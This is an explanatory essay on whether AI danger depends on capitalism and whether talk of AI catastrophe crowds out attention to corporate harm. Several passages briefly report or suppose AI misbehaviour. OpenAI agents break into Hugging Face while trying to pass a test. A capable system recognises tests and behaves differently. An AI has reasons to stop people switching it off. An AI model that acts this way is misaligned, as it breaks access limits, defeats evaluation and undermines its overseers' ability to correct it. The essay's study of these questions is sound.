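When Lovely presented his 2024 Jacobin article to an online forum of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, one reader objected to the slogan "capitalism versus humanity". The reader accepted that competition between companies speeds AI up and makes safety harder, but doubted that another system would do much better. The reader pointed out that the Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalists, and claimed that in 1980 it spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. The reader added that China's AI industry largely follows priorities that the state sets in its national plans.

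A second reader gave a reason to expect AI to advance faster under capitalism. Progress in AI depends heavily on computers, and under capitalism whoever buys the computers keeps the income from them. A company that expects AI to be lucrative will therefore buy as many as it can. A planner could decide to spend 20 per cent of GDP on computers, but the officials who would have to push for this would gain little from it personally. The second reader mostly took this as a point in capitalism's favour, though someone who thinks AI is arriving too fast could equally use it against capitalism. The first reader agreed that capitalism speeds up AI but thought the effect too small to make the economic system the main issue.

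Lovely replied that the philosopher David Chalmers had told him much the same thing, that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. But he found it interesting that the leading laboratories were all corporations. He said governments want growth and military advantage, but also stability and popular support, which AGI might undermine. He added that the risk of extinction is an externality, and that governments are more likely than firms to pay to reduce such risks.

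Soviet history gives some support to both readers. By Western estimates, the Soviet Union spent around 15 per cent of its GDP on the military in the 1980s, although no official could own shares in a missile factory. Fear of a rival provided the motive that profit provides elsewhere. But spending on research doesn't guarantee progress, and in civilian computing the Soviet Union fell so far behind that its engineers copied IBM's machines from the late 1960s. A planned economy would probably build AI quickly if its leaders saw it as a weapon, but slowly if they saw it as an office tool.

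Capitalist countries also differ. According to an IMF (2025) article, Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones by 1980, but Japan's advantage came more from refining Western products than from inventing new ones. About two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. Companies in an economy like that might compete to make existing AI cheap and reliable, and leave others to race to build the next model.

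### How much care developers take

Competition can lead all developers to invest less in safety than they would like, as the two-developer example showed and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues. *Capitalism and the very long term* (Venkatesh, 2025) gives further reasons for carelessness, some of which would apply even to a company with no competitors. Venkatesh imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a slightly useful technology that makes human extinction more likely. Its shareholders would consider the danger to themselves but not to billions of other people. Those people could in theory pay Alphabet to hold the technology back, but each would prefer to let the others pay, and people not yet born cannot pay. If an unusually moral chief executive held it back anyway, investors would move their money to a less scrupulous firm and the board would replace her.

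Investors also discount the future. At 1.7 per cent a year, the average return on long-term American government debt after inflation, they would prefer $20 today to $100 in a century. Venkatesh thinks they therefore neglect distant harms. Discounting matters a great deal for the climate but much less for AI if the people who fear AI most are right about the timing, because at the same rate a loss ten years away still counts for about 84 per cent of its value.

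Future people can't vote either, so governments may neglect them too. Venkatesh answers that at least some voters care about other people, and that politicians can act on that concern without going bankrupt, whereas a company that puts altruism before profit loses to one that doesn't. He is more confident that society should restrain capitalism than that it should replace it. *Ethics of the Far Future* rejects even the claim that capitalism systematically shuts out the interests of future people. Someone who accepts that claim could still support only taxes and regulation, which many economists who favour capitalism also want.

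### Accidents under state ownership

We can judge how careful governments are in practice partly from history. In the spring of 1979, two dangerous plants failed within a week of each other. On 28 March, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a privately owned nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. The company played the accident down at first, but reporters and federal inspectors soon contradicted it, and a presidential commission published its report that October.

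Five days after the Pennsylvania accident, anthrax spores escaped from a military factory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and that the machines ran for several hours. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

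The private owners in Pennsylvania had not been especially careful. The kind of valve that stuck at Three Mile Island had already stuck at another American reactor in 1977. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned that operators might react wrongly, but his warning never reached the plant's staff. The two countries differed more clearly in how soon the public learned what had gone wrong, which took months in the United States and thirteen years in the Soviet Union.

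The Sverdlovsk factory belonged to the largest biological weapons programme known. In April 1974, two years after signing a treaty to ban such weapons, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an agency that looked civilian and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. The Soviet Union had already hidden an accident in 1971, when a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea caused a smallpox outbreak that infected ten people and killed three. Most of the world heard of it only in 2002.

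The United States, by contrast, ended its research on offensive biological weapons in November 1969, when President Nixon also ordered the stockpiles destroyed. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* connects his decision with growing pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and the defoliant Agent Orange in Vietnam. Both governments ran their own programmes, so ownership cannot explain why the United States stopped and the Soviet Union expanded. Americans' freedom to protest probably explains part of the difference. Nixon was also giving up little, because he still had nuclear weapons to rely on.

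The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 shows that managers can face pressure to produce even without shareholders. Operators were about to begin a safety test when a grid controller in Kyiv made them wait about nine hours because he needed the electricity, which left the test to the night shift. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods caused a surge of power. Soviet specialists had known of the flaw since at least 1983 and had not properly warned the operators. The authorities took about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town and said nothing in public until after a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

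A capitalist democracy can behave in much the same way when it fears a rival. The American government owned the factories that made its nuclear weapons and paid companies to run them. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet bomb test, staff at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine so that the military could practise detecting Soviet plants. This was several hundred times as much as later escaped at Three Mile Island. People living downwind found out in 1986, after journalists and campaigners pressed for the documents.

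Rocky Flats, a government-owned factory near Denver, made plutonium parts for bombs. In June 1989 the FBI raided it over environmental crimes, and in 1992 the contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $18.5 million. One part of the American government could investigate a plant that belonged to another, and courts could punish a private contractor. No Soviet agency had that kind of independence from the military. But even the American public waited 37 years to learn about a radioactive release at Hanford.

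The cases suggest that secrecy and military rivalry can make developers careless even without a profit motive. They are not a representative sample of public ownership, because governments keep weapons programmes unusually secret. France's state electricity company has run dozens of reactors for decades without a disaster like Chernobyl. The cases also involve materials that cannot plan, so they show how institutions handle accidents but not whether any institution could control an AI that resisted it.

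### Whether profit makes developers careful

Defenders of markets can point out that customers pay for reliability, and that a company whose agent deletes its clients' files will lose clients. Sanders and Schneier, who are otherwise critical of the industry, give some evidence for this. The big developers prioritized fixing models that lacked context or fell for stupid tricks, and their models now stay within their guardrails better. But developers have done less about models that flatter users or give confident answers without evidence. Users enjoy flattery and often cannot detect false confidence. Companies seem to profit from the kind of reliability that buyers notice.

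Legal liability could extend this discipline to harm that falls on other people. If a company has to pay for the damage its AI does, it has a reason to prevent it even when its customers don't care. But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would gain if the firm spent $100 million to remove the risk. The firm can lose only its $10 billion, though, so the risk costs its owners $10 million on average, and they will not spend ten times that to remove it. Liability gives a company no reason at all to prevent extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

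Reputation has similar limits as a check on companies. It works well for airlines, because everyone hears about a crash and passengers can choose another airline. It worked much more slowly on Purdue, the maker of OxyContin.

Still, liability often restrains governments even less. In 1984 people who had developed cancer downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada won a case against the American government, but an appeals court overturned the judgment in 1987 because the law protects the government's policy choices from such suits. Congress approved compensation in 1990. Someone who wants the state to develop AI instead of companies would have to find another way to make the developer careful.

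### What developers build AI to do

Profit affects what AI is built to do as well as how safe it is. Investors who want quick returns steer developers towards whatever makes money soonest, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks. For many companies that means software that can replace employees, which needs to act by itself for long periods. Commercial demand therefore favours agents of the kind that broke into Hugging Face over programs that only answer questions.

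States have other purposes, which are not necessarily safer. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes a Soviet institute that, from 1935, developed anthrax vaccines that helped reduce cases in cattle and people tenfold. Its researchers also learned to make the vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics, which would be as useful in a weapon as in treating patients. A public AI laboratory could likewise switch from looking for new medicines to looking for new ways to attack power grids.

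O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, make a more ambitious argument about purpose. They belong to the *post-growth* school of economics, whose members want rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth and aim for well-being within environmental limits. They argue that people cannot expect to align AI with human values while the economy around it is not aligned with those values. In their view, an economy that seeks endless growth would train its AI to seek it too, and a superintelligence with that goal might treat people as material for its own expansion.

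Their alternative is *satisficing*, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. An AI might have to keep everyone supplied with food, health care and energy while staying within limits on emissions and water use. O'Neill and colleagues think it is harder to imagine such a system turning into the paper-clip machine than one told to maximise GDP. They also propose caps on the energy or computing power that AI can use, and a preference for specialised tools over agents. The main laboratories would become non-profit bodies under collective ownership, or part of an international institution like CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments fund together.

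The evidence O'Neill and colleagues offer is mostly about how fast AI is changing and which jobs it will affect. The computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. The difficulty of the tasks that models can complete doubled about every seven months, and if that continues, models in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by this measure. In a new analysis of 417 occupations, they found that the jobs easiest to automate in 2013 tended to be less satisfying. With estimates from 2023, that pattern weakens or even reverses, so AI now threatens work that people value. But all of this evidence comes from the existing economy, and they do not compare AI developers in different economic systems, so their claim that a post-growth economy would be much safer rests on reasoning alone.

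The weakest part of that reasoning is the step from the economy's goal to the AI's goal. Companies train models to predict text, give answers people like and finish tasks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were trying to pass a test, not to raise GDP or even OpenAI's revenue. A workers' cooperative that rewarded its agents the same way would probably have ended up with similar agents.

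Non-capitalist economies have also pursued growth. The Soviet Union's five-year plans set output targets, and officials who missed them could lose their jobs. If the pursuit of growth is what makes AI dangerous, replacing private owners with Soviet-style planners would not help.

Satisficing is useful, but it doesn't remove the danger. Bostrom considered an AI that has to make at least a million paper clips. Afterwards, it might still be only 99.9 per cent sure that it counted correctly, so it could build more and more equipment to check. It would have no reason to make endless clips, but it would still have a reason to become more certain. An AI ordered to guarantee everyone's food supply would likewise have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since people might go hungry if it stopped.

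Caps on computing power and a preference for tools are more promising, because they would restrain both companies and ministries without first requiring a new economic system. O'Neill and colleagues note that in April 2026 the median forecast on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system in 2032. If that is even roughly right, it will arrive long before any large country has given up growth.

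Changing the ownership of one laboratory at a time may not be enough either. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computers. O'Neill and colleagues could take this as support, since it suggests that a charity surrounded by rivals and investors will come to resemble them.

They also quote Hinton, who told the Financial Times in 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers and make most people poorer. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said. He was talking about unemployment, where the claim that the danger depends on the economic system is most convincing, because someone has to decide to dismiss the workers and someone else could decide to share the gains. The claim is less convincing for loss of control of an AI, which could happen without anyone deciding that it should.

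### Whether people can refuse

Most people under capitalism need a wage, so an employee who objects to working under an AI's supervision may have to accept it. Her employer may also have little choice if competitors are cutting costs. Customers can also find AI hard to avoid. Sanders and Schneier complain that companies want to run it on every web search and every interaction with a phone, though the technology doesn't require this.

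Chiang's Denmark test works well here. Someone with free health care and generous unemployment benefits can afford to turn down a job she thinks is degrading or dangerous, and an engineer with the same security can afford to resign from a laboratory she thinks is reckless.

But capitalism also gives people other places to work. Coxon could leave Anthropic, find another employer and tell millions of people why he had left, and the company could not stop newspapers from printing it. Leon Trotsky, who opposed capitalism, wrote in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937) that in a country where the state is the only employer, opposition means slow starvation. Weber had warned for the same reason against merging public and private officials into a single hierarchy. An economy of independent cooperatives might avoid this problem, which is one reason ending capitalism would not have to mean state control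 of the economy.

People can refuse a risk only if they know about it. The families around Hanford drank milk from cows that grazed on contaminated grass, and they could not object because nobody told them about the contamination. No economic system lets anyone refuse the worst outcome, because if an AI that nobody can stop escapes from a laboratory in one country, it will endanger people in countries that voted to ban it.

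### China's mixture of state and market

China might seem to provide the missing comparison, since its government directs the economy far more than the American government does. Sanders and Schneier describe Chinese developers as working in a different political and economic system. With the state's encouragement, these developers make smaller, cheaper models and give them away. People can train such models on older chips and run some on a personal computer. The leading American companies concentrate on very large models and tell investors how much these models cost.

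But companies still compete under the Chinese state. Rapley (2025) writes that the government first supports many firms. Provincial governments compete to meet national growth targets, and each steers resources to its own local companies. In the United States, he argues, rich companies use their political influence to limit competition, and capital flows to a few giants. On his account, AI companies compete more in China than in the United States, partly because Chinese officials set up that competition.

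China's example is good evidence that a state can influence what companies build. But the state's preferences may explain only part of the difference, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and a developer with fewer good chips has to use them efficiently whatever its government wants. The example also provides little evidence about how careful developers are, since neither Rapley nor Sanders and Schneier compare how thoroughly Chinese and American developers test their models.

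Giving models away has mixed effects on people's ability to refuse. A hospital with its own copy of a model doesn't have to accept a supplier's terms. But once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Sanders and Schneier conclude from China's success that pledges to scale back the use of AI are futile. Their argument is good against an American pledge that China ignores, but weaker against an agreement that both governments can check. China's AI companies also include private firms competing for profit. China is therefore another mixture of capitalism and state direction, so it does not show what AI would be like without capitalism.

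### Firms, states and a public laboratory

The claim that the danger depends on the economic system is easier to judge if public ownership is considered separately from races between governments. The last column of this table therefore describes a hypothetical publicly owned laboratory with no rivals. It would answer to elected bodies, and outside inspectors and journalists could examine its work.

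| Channel | Rival firms | Rival states | A single accountable public developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | High, because investors and customers leave a firm that falls behind | High if leaders see a military threat, otherwise often slow | Could be slow, as long as no rival appears |
| Care | Better for faults that buyers notice than for harm to others | Poor when secrecy hides warnings and accidents | Probably better, though budgets and political deadlines remain |
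| Purpose | Whatever people with money will buy, including replacements for workers | Security, surveillance and national standing | Whatever elected bodies choose |
| Refusal | People can change employer or supplier if they can afford to | Citizens may not know what there is to refuse | Citizens can vote against a project but cannot turn to a competitor |

Rival firms and rival states both do badly, for somewhat different reasons, and the public laboratory in the last column looks better than either on speed and care. This supports a limited version of the dependence claim, that competing for profit is one of several arrangements that make AI more dangerous than it has to be. But no such laboratory exists. It would require every government able to build a competitor to agree not to, and it would hold so much power that its accountability might not last.

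It would also face the same technical problems. Public employees could reward the wrong thing, as the people who trained the racing boat did, or reward the right thing and still get a system with the wrong goal. Tests may not reveal this, because a capable system can recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere. People also need some way to check work that is too fast or difficult for them to follow, and to shut down a system that has reasons to stop them.

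It is still uncertain how hard these problems are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. If the problems are easy, a careful company might solve them, and most of the remaining danger would come from haste. If they are very hard, a public laboratory would need to be willing to stop, perhaps for decades, after spending a lot of public money.

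## Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out talk of corporate harm

Someone can accept that runaway AI would be dangerous whoever built it and still object that people talk about it too much. Lennard (2026) raised this objection in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* on 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. She did not want to waste time guessing whether Altman, Amodei and Musk believed their own warnings, and wrote that either way the warnings offer "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI. She was also suspicious of the timing, because the executives spoke up just as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

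Later that month Marcetic made a milder version of the claim in Jacobin. He thinks it reasonable to worry about rogue agents and superintelligence, but says that fixation on them makes people forget what AI already does. He cites a CNN report about an analyst at an American special operations command who used a chatbot that spring to compile a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. Nobody had lost control of the chatbot, but it invented parts for a nuclear weapons programme and the analyst trusted it. Military planes had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials looked into the report and called off the boarding.

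The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* is also about obedient AI. It describes how the Israeli army used a tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. On this view, speculation about AI that escapes control helps people avoid thinking about AI that follows orders. These examples involve armies as much as companies. Alarm about runaway AI supposedly displaces attention to many different harms, from targeting software to lost jobs and polluted water, and it might do so for some of them but not others.

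Luccioni and LaCroix's November paper, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), offers the most developed theory of how talk of catastrophe could crowd out talk of corporate harm. It starts from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a *moral panic*, in which the press exaggerates a minor incident, politicians and experts condemn the culprits, and a marginal group takes the blame for anxieties that have deeper causes. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that with AI, the alarm comes from the executives who sell the product, and the culprit is an imaginary machine with a will of its own.

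They also describe *symptomatic reductionism*, treating a problem with social causes as if it consisted only of its most visible symptom. If the symptom is a disobedient AI, the remedy is better engineering, and people stop asking who owns the data, who pays for the electricity and who keeps the profits. Their example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where they think talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like quirks of the agents' behaviour.

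A moral panic is by definition an outcry out of proportion to the harm, so calling fear of runaway AI a moral panic assumes that the danger is small. Luccioni and LaCroix also offer little evidence that the displacement happens. When they write that debate about a future AI means questions of ownership and resources are "systematically pushed to the side", they cite one of LaCroix's earlier works, not a count of articles or hearings.

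### Where displacement could happen

Talk of catastrophe could crowd out attention to corporate harm in people's worries, in the news, in legislatures, in research budgets, or in the remedies people think of. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A reader may worry about her job as much as ever while her newspaper drops a story about layoffs to make room for Coxon. A legislature may hold as many hearings on AI at work as before, but hear only from engineers.

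The answer also depends on whether displacement means a smaller share of attention or a smaller amount. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI in August, including 60 on corporate harm and 10 on extinction. In September it prints 200, including 80 on corporate harm and 100 on extinction. The share on corporate harm has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, but readers get 20 more articles about it. The amount is probably the better measure for a newspaper's website, which can always publish another article. In a legislature with a fixed number of sitting days, a smaller share usually means fewer hours.

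Even if talk of catastrophe does crowd out talk of corporate harm, that doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake. A fire in a hospital kitchen would rightly interrupt a meeting about nurses' pay. To justify their objection, Lennard and Marcetic also need to show that the danger of extinction is too small or too distant to deserve the attention it gets.

### What alarming headlines do to other worries

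The most direct test concerns individual worry. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not tone. Participants read five items about existential risk, five about immediate harms, or five about benefits, while a control group read nothing.

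Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. As expected, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If alarm about extinction displaces other worries, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms.

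| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
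| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means a change of this size would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

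Six of the seven changes go in the opposite direction from displacement, although only one of those six is statistically significant. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, which just misses significance. It deserves some weight, because one would expect displacement to work through the idea that "extinction makes everything else look small". But the third study, which was larger, did not reproduce the drop. Its figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which makes a drop of 0.42 hard to believe.

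The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or jobs. In the third study, people also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This counts against the idea that the public is preoccupied with catastrophe, though the answers date from 2024, two years before Coxon's posts.

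The experiments are weaker evidence about what people do when they have to choose between dangers. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but an activist with one free evening a week has to pick one meeting. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the dangers and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which are closer to a choice, but the main text of their article reports neither result. And the control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper an article about extinction takes the place of another article. Someone who reads about Coxon instead of a polluting data centre may never learn that the data centre exists.

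### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have studied the same question about climate change for much longer. Elke Weber, who studies how people judge risk, proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about one threat falls when another becomes more pressing. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she said this explained why American concern about the climate dipped after the September 2001 attacks and again during the 2008 financial crisis.

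The pandemic was an unusually good test of whether one worry displaces another, because a frightening new threat arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to climate politics. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent COVID-19.

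Yet people talked about the climate much less. In the same study, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent in the months after it began. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. It found that they shared 80 per cent less about climate change as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

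*Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which Elke Weber herself co-wrote, distinguished worry from attention. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), found the same pattern for terrorism. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts.

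Lost attention could still reduce worry later. In experiments described by CU Boulder (2020), directing people's attention to an environmental risk even briefly made it seem more frightening and more worth tackling. If the reverse is also true, a danger that stays out of the news long enough may come to seem less serious. Evensen and colleagues suggest that worry about climate change persisted through the pandemic because climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Fear of losing one's job probably has that status too. Worry about a data centre's water supply is newer and may depend more on news coverage.

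*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts the finite pool of worry with two other ways one threat might affect concern about another. In *rational prioritisation*, people compare several dangers and decide that some can wait. In *affect generalisation*, worry spreads from one danger to others. Someone who has run out of worry may neglect her own interests, but someone who has compared the dangers is dealing with the one she judges more urgent. If worry spreads, alarm about AI causing extinction should help campaigners against corporate harm. The rise of 0.18 in Hoes and Gilardi's first study fits this possibility.

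Worry may also spread more easily between two dangers from AI than between a virus and the climate, because the same companies are responsible for both AI dangers. For the same reason, the two AI dangers may compete more for news coverage. An editor can run an article about the virus beside one about the climate on the front page, but may think two articles about Anthropic are too many.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

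Critics have complained that talk of catastrophe crowds out talk of corporate harm since at least 2023, when scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Soon afterwards, Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, urged policymakers to concentrate on stopping people from using the technology to hurt others. Critics usually made the point in interviews and opinion pieces, with little space to explain how the distraction would work. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to fill in the missing steps of the argument.

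Their version has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

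Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Swoboda and colleagues add that more investment need not reduce attention to present harms, since it could fund work on both those harms and catastrophic risks.

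Executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and they used it to play down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues infer from this that executives' influence comes from money and power, not from talk of catastrophe. They grant that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but think evidence of larger risks strengthens the case for regulating those executives now.

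They found little sign that companies were steering debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Former OpenAI employees had complained that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the public to hear about danger. This part of the argument is now the most clearly out of date. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies discussed future risks in public at length, so companies are now steering debate towards the future, whatever effect that has.

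Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. A year later he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk and vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill about AI managers. But he also signed a law on companion chatbots that autumn, and employers had their own reasons to oppose the bill about managers, so it is hard to blame the veto on talk of extinction.

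Under the second premise, attention and regulation are fixed in quantity. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a rule against a present harm may also reduce a future risk. For example, in the case of the Chinese ship in Marcetic's article, a chatbot's ordinary mistake could have started a fight between two nuclear powers. A rule that officers must check such reports would guard against both the mistake and the war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more generally that harm from existing AI can magnify other existential risks.

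Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some distraction. Someone who worries mainly about biased decisions may want developers to spend their time removing prejudice from the training data, which may do nothing to stop a powerful system from pursuing the wrong goal. Because a safety team has limited time, its members must choose between these kinds of work.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and so has an interest in the answer. But readers can check most of the evidence, and the paper's doubts about cause and effect are sound. The paper mostly shows that critics have not proved the distraction, which leaves open whether it occurred. Its reconstruction of the distraction argument also attributes most of the distraction to companies and politicians, although newspaper editors could cause it on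 their own if they find extinction a more exciting subject than overtime pay.

### Research money and public bodies

Swoboda and colleagues also report that foundations went on funding groups that work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the first wave of alarm that spring, it awarded the group another $1.33 million over three years. These grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but they don't show what foundations might have given if nobody had mentioned extinction, or how many young researchers chose to study runaway AI because the salaries were better.

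The best evidence of displacement inside an institution comes from the British government. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on "the most serious risks" rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute thus set aside a present harm, but the risks it turned to included crime, cyberattacks and weapons as well as loss of control. Ministers were also courting AI companies, and may have been glad to drop a subject that embarrassed those companies.

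Resisting talk of extinction does not necessarily bring corporate harm to the top of the agenda. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Those issues included cyberattacks, terrorist material, child abuse images and disinformation, but not wages or market power. Critics who want Parliament to discuss wages and market power therefore have to compete for attention with concerns about ordinary crime as well as superintelligence.

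*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, gives a roughly right reading of Hoes and Gilardi's results. It concludes that the results count against the claim that talk of catastrophe simply distracts individuals, but leave open whether such talk affects institutions' agendas, funding, choice of experts and regulatory attention.

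### Whether the alarm of autumn 2026 carried other demands with it

The opposition to data centres that Lennard described did not obviously weaken after the warnings of September 2026. It should have if the warnings had drawn attention away from corporate harm. Luccioni and LaCroix wrote in November that it had become one of the most bipartisan issues in the midterm elections, and that most Americans were against building more data centres. New York state, San Francisco and Thailand were among the places that had temporarily halted construction. Opposition might have grown even faster without Coxon, but any displacement was too weak to stop it.

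Luccioni and LaCroix also describe the posters at protests against AI, which show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. They take this mix as a sign that protesters are confused about what they oppose. It could equally mean that fear of killer robots brings people to protests where they learn about AI's water use.

Several writers who complained about the alarm also noticed that it helped them. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* claims that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do. But it also calls the new mood good news because it led lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation, with a stalled bipartisan safety bill in Congress and a flurry of action by states and cities. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, describes the extinction headlines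 in the New York Times and the Financial Times with some distaste, then mentions the several thousand dollars that Anthropic owes him under a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The headlines may have given him the occasion to tell readers of the Irish Times about that money.

Columns like these are a biased sample, because commentators write about whatever is in the news and like to disagree with it. They show that alarm about AI gives critics of business a chance to make their case. They can't show what reporters were doing, and a reporter who spent the month on Coxon wasn't covering other stories, such as a planning meeting about a data centre.

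Some campaigners deliberately combine demands to prevent catastrophe with demands to curb corporate power. The Nation concluded that people should both be afraid and regulate aggressively, and Jacobin argued that dealing with either lost jobs or security dangers would mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Sanders had attacked corporations for decades before he proposed to ban superintelligence. Public Citizen's lawsuit brought a children's safety campaigner into a complaint about catastrophe. But all of them were already hostile to the companies, so their example does not show that alarm about AI turns anyone else against corporate power.

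Polls could show whether fear of catastrophe crowds out concern about corporate harm, but the figures so far are of limited use. David Shor found that most voters think an AI threat to humanity is at least somewhat likely, but this doesn't show whether those voters care more or less than others about wages and electricity bills. Even if they cared more, that might be because some people dislike everything about AI. A pollster would have to survey the same voters before and after the alarm, as Evensen and colleagues did with climate change.

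### The remedies people think of

The displacement that Luccioni and LaCroix describe is the hardest to detect, because it could occur even if worry, coverage and hearings all increased. People might discuss AI constantly and still treat it as a problem for engineers. The Contrarian describes this using the writer Dan Davies's term *accountability sink*, which means an arrangement that lets everyone pass on the blame until nobody has it. An AI that seems to make its own decisions would be a good accountability sink for a company.

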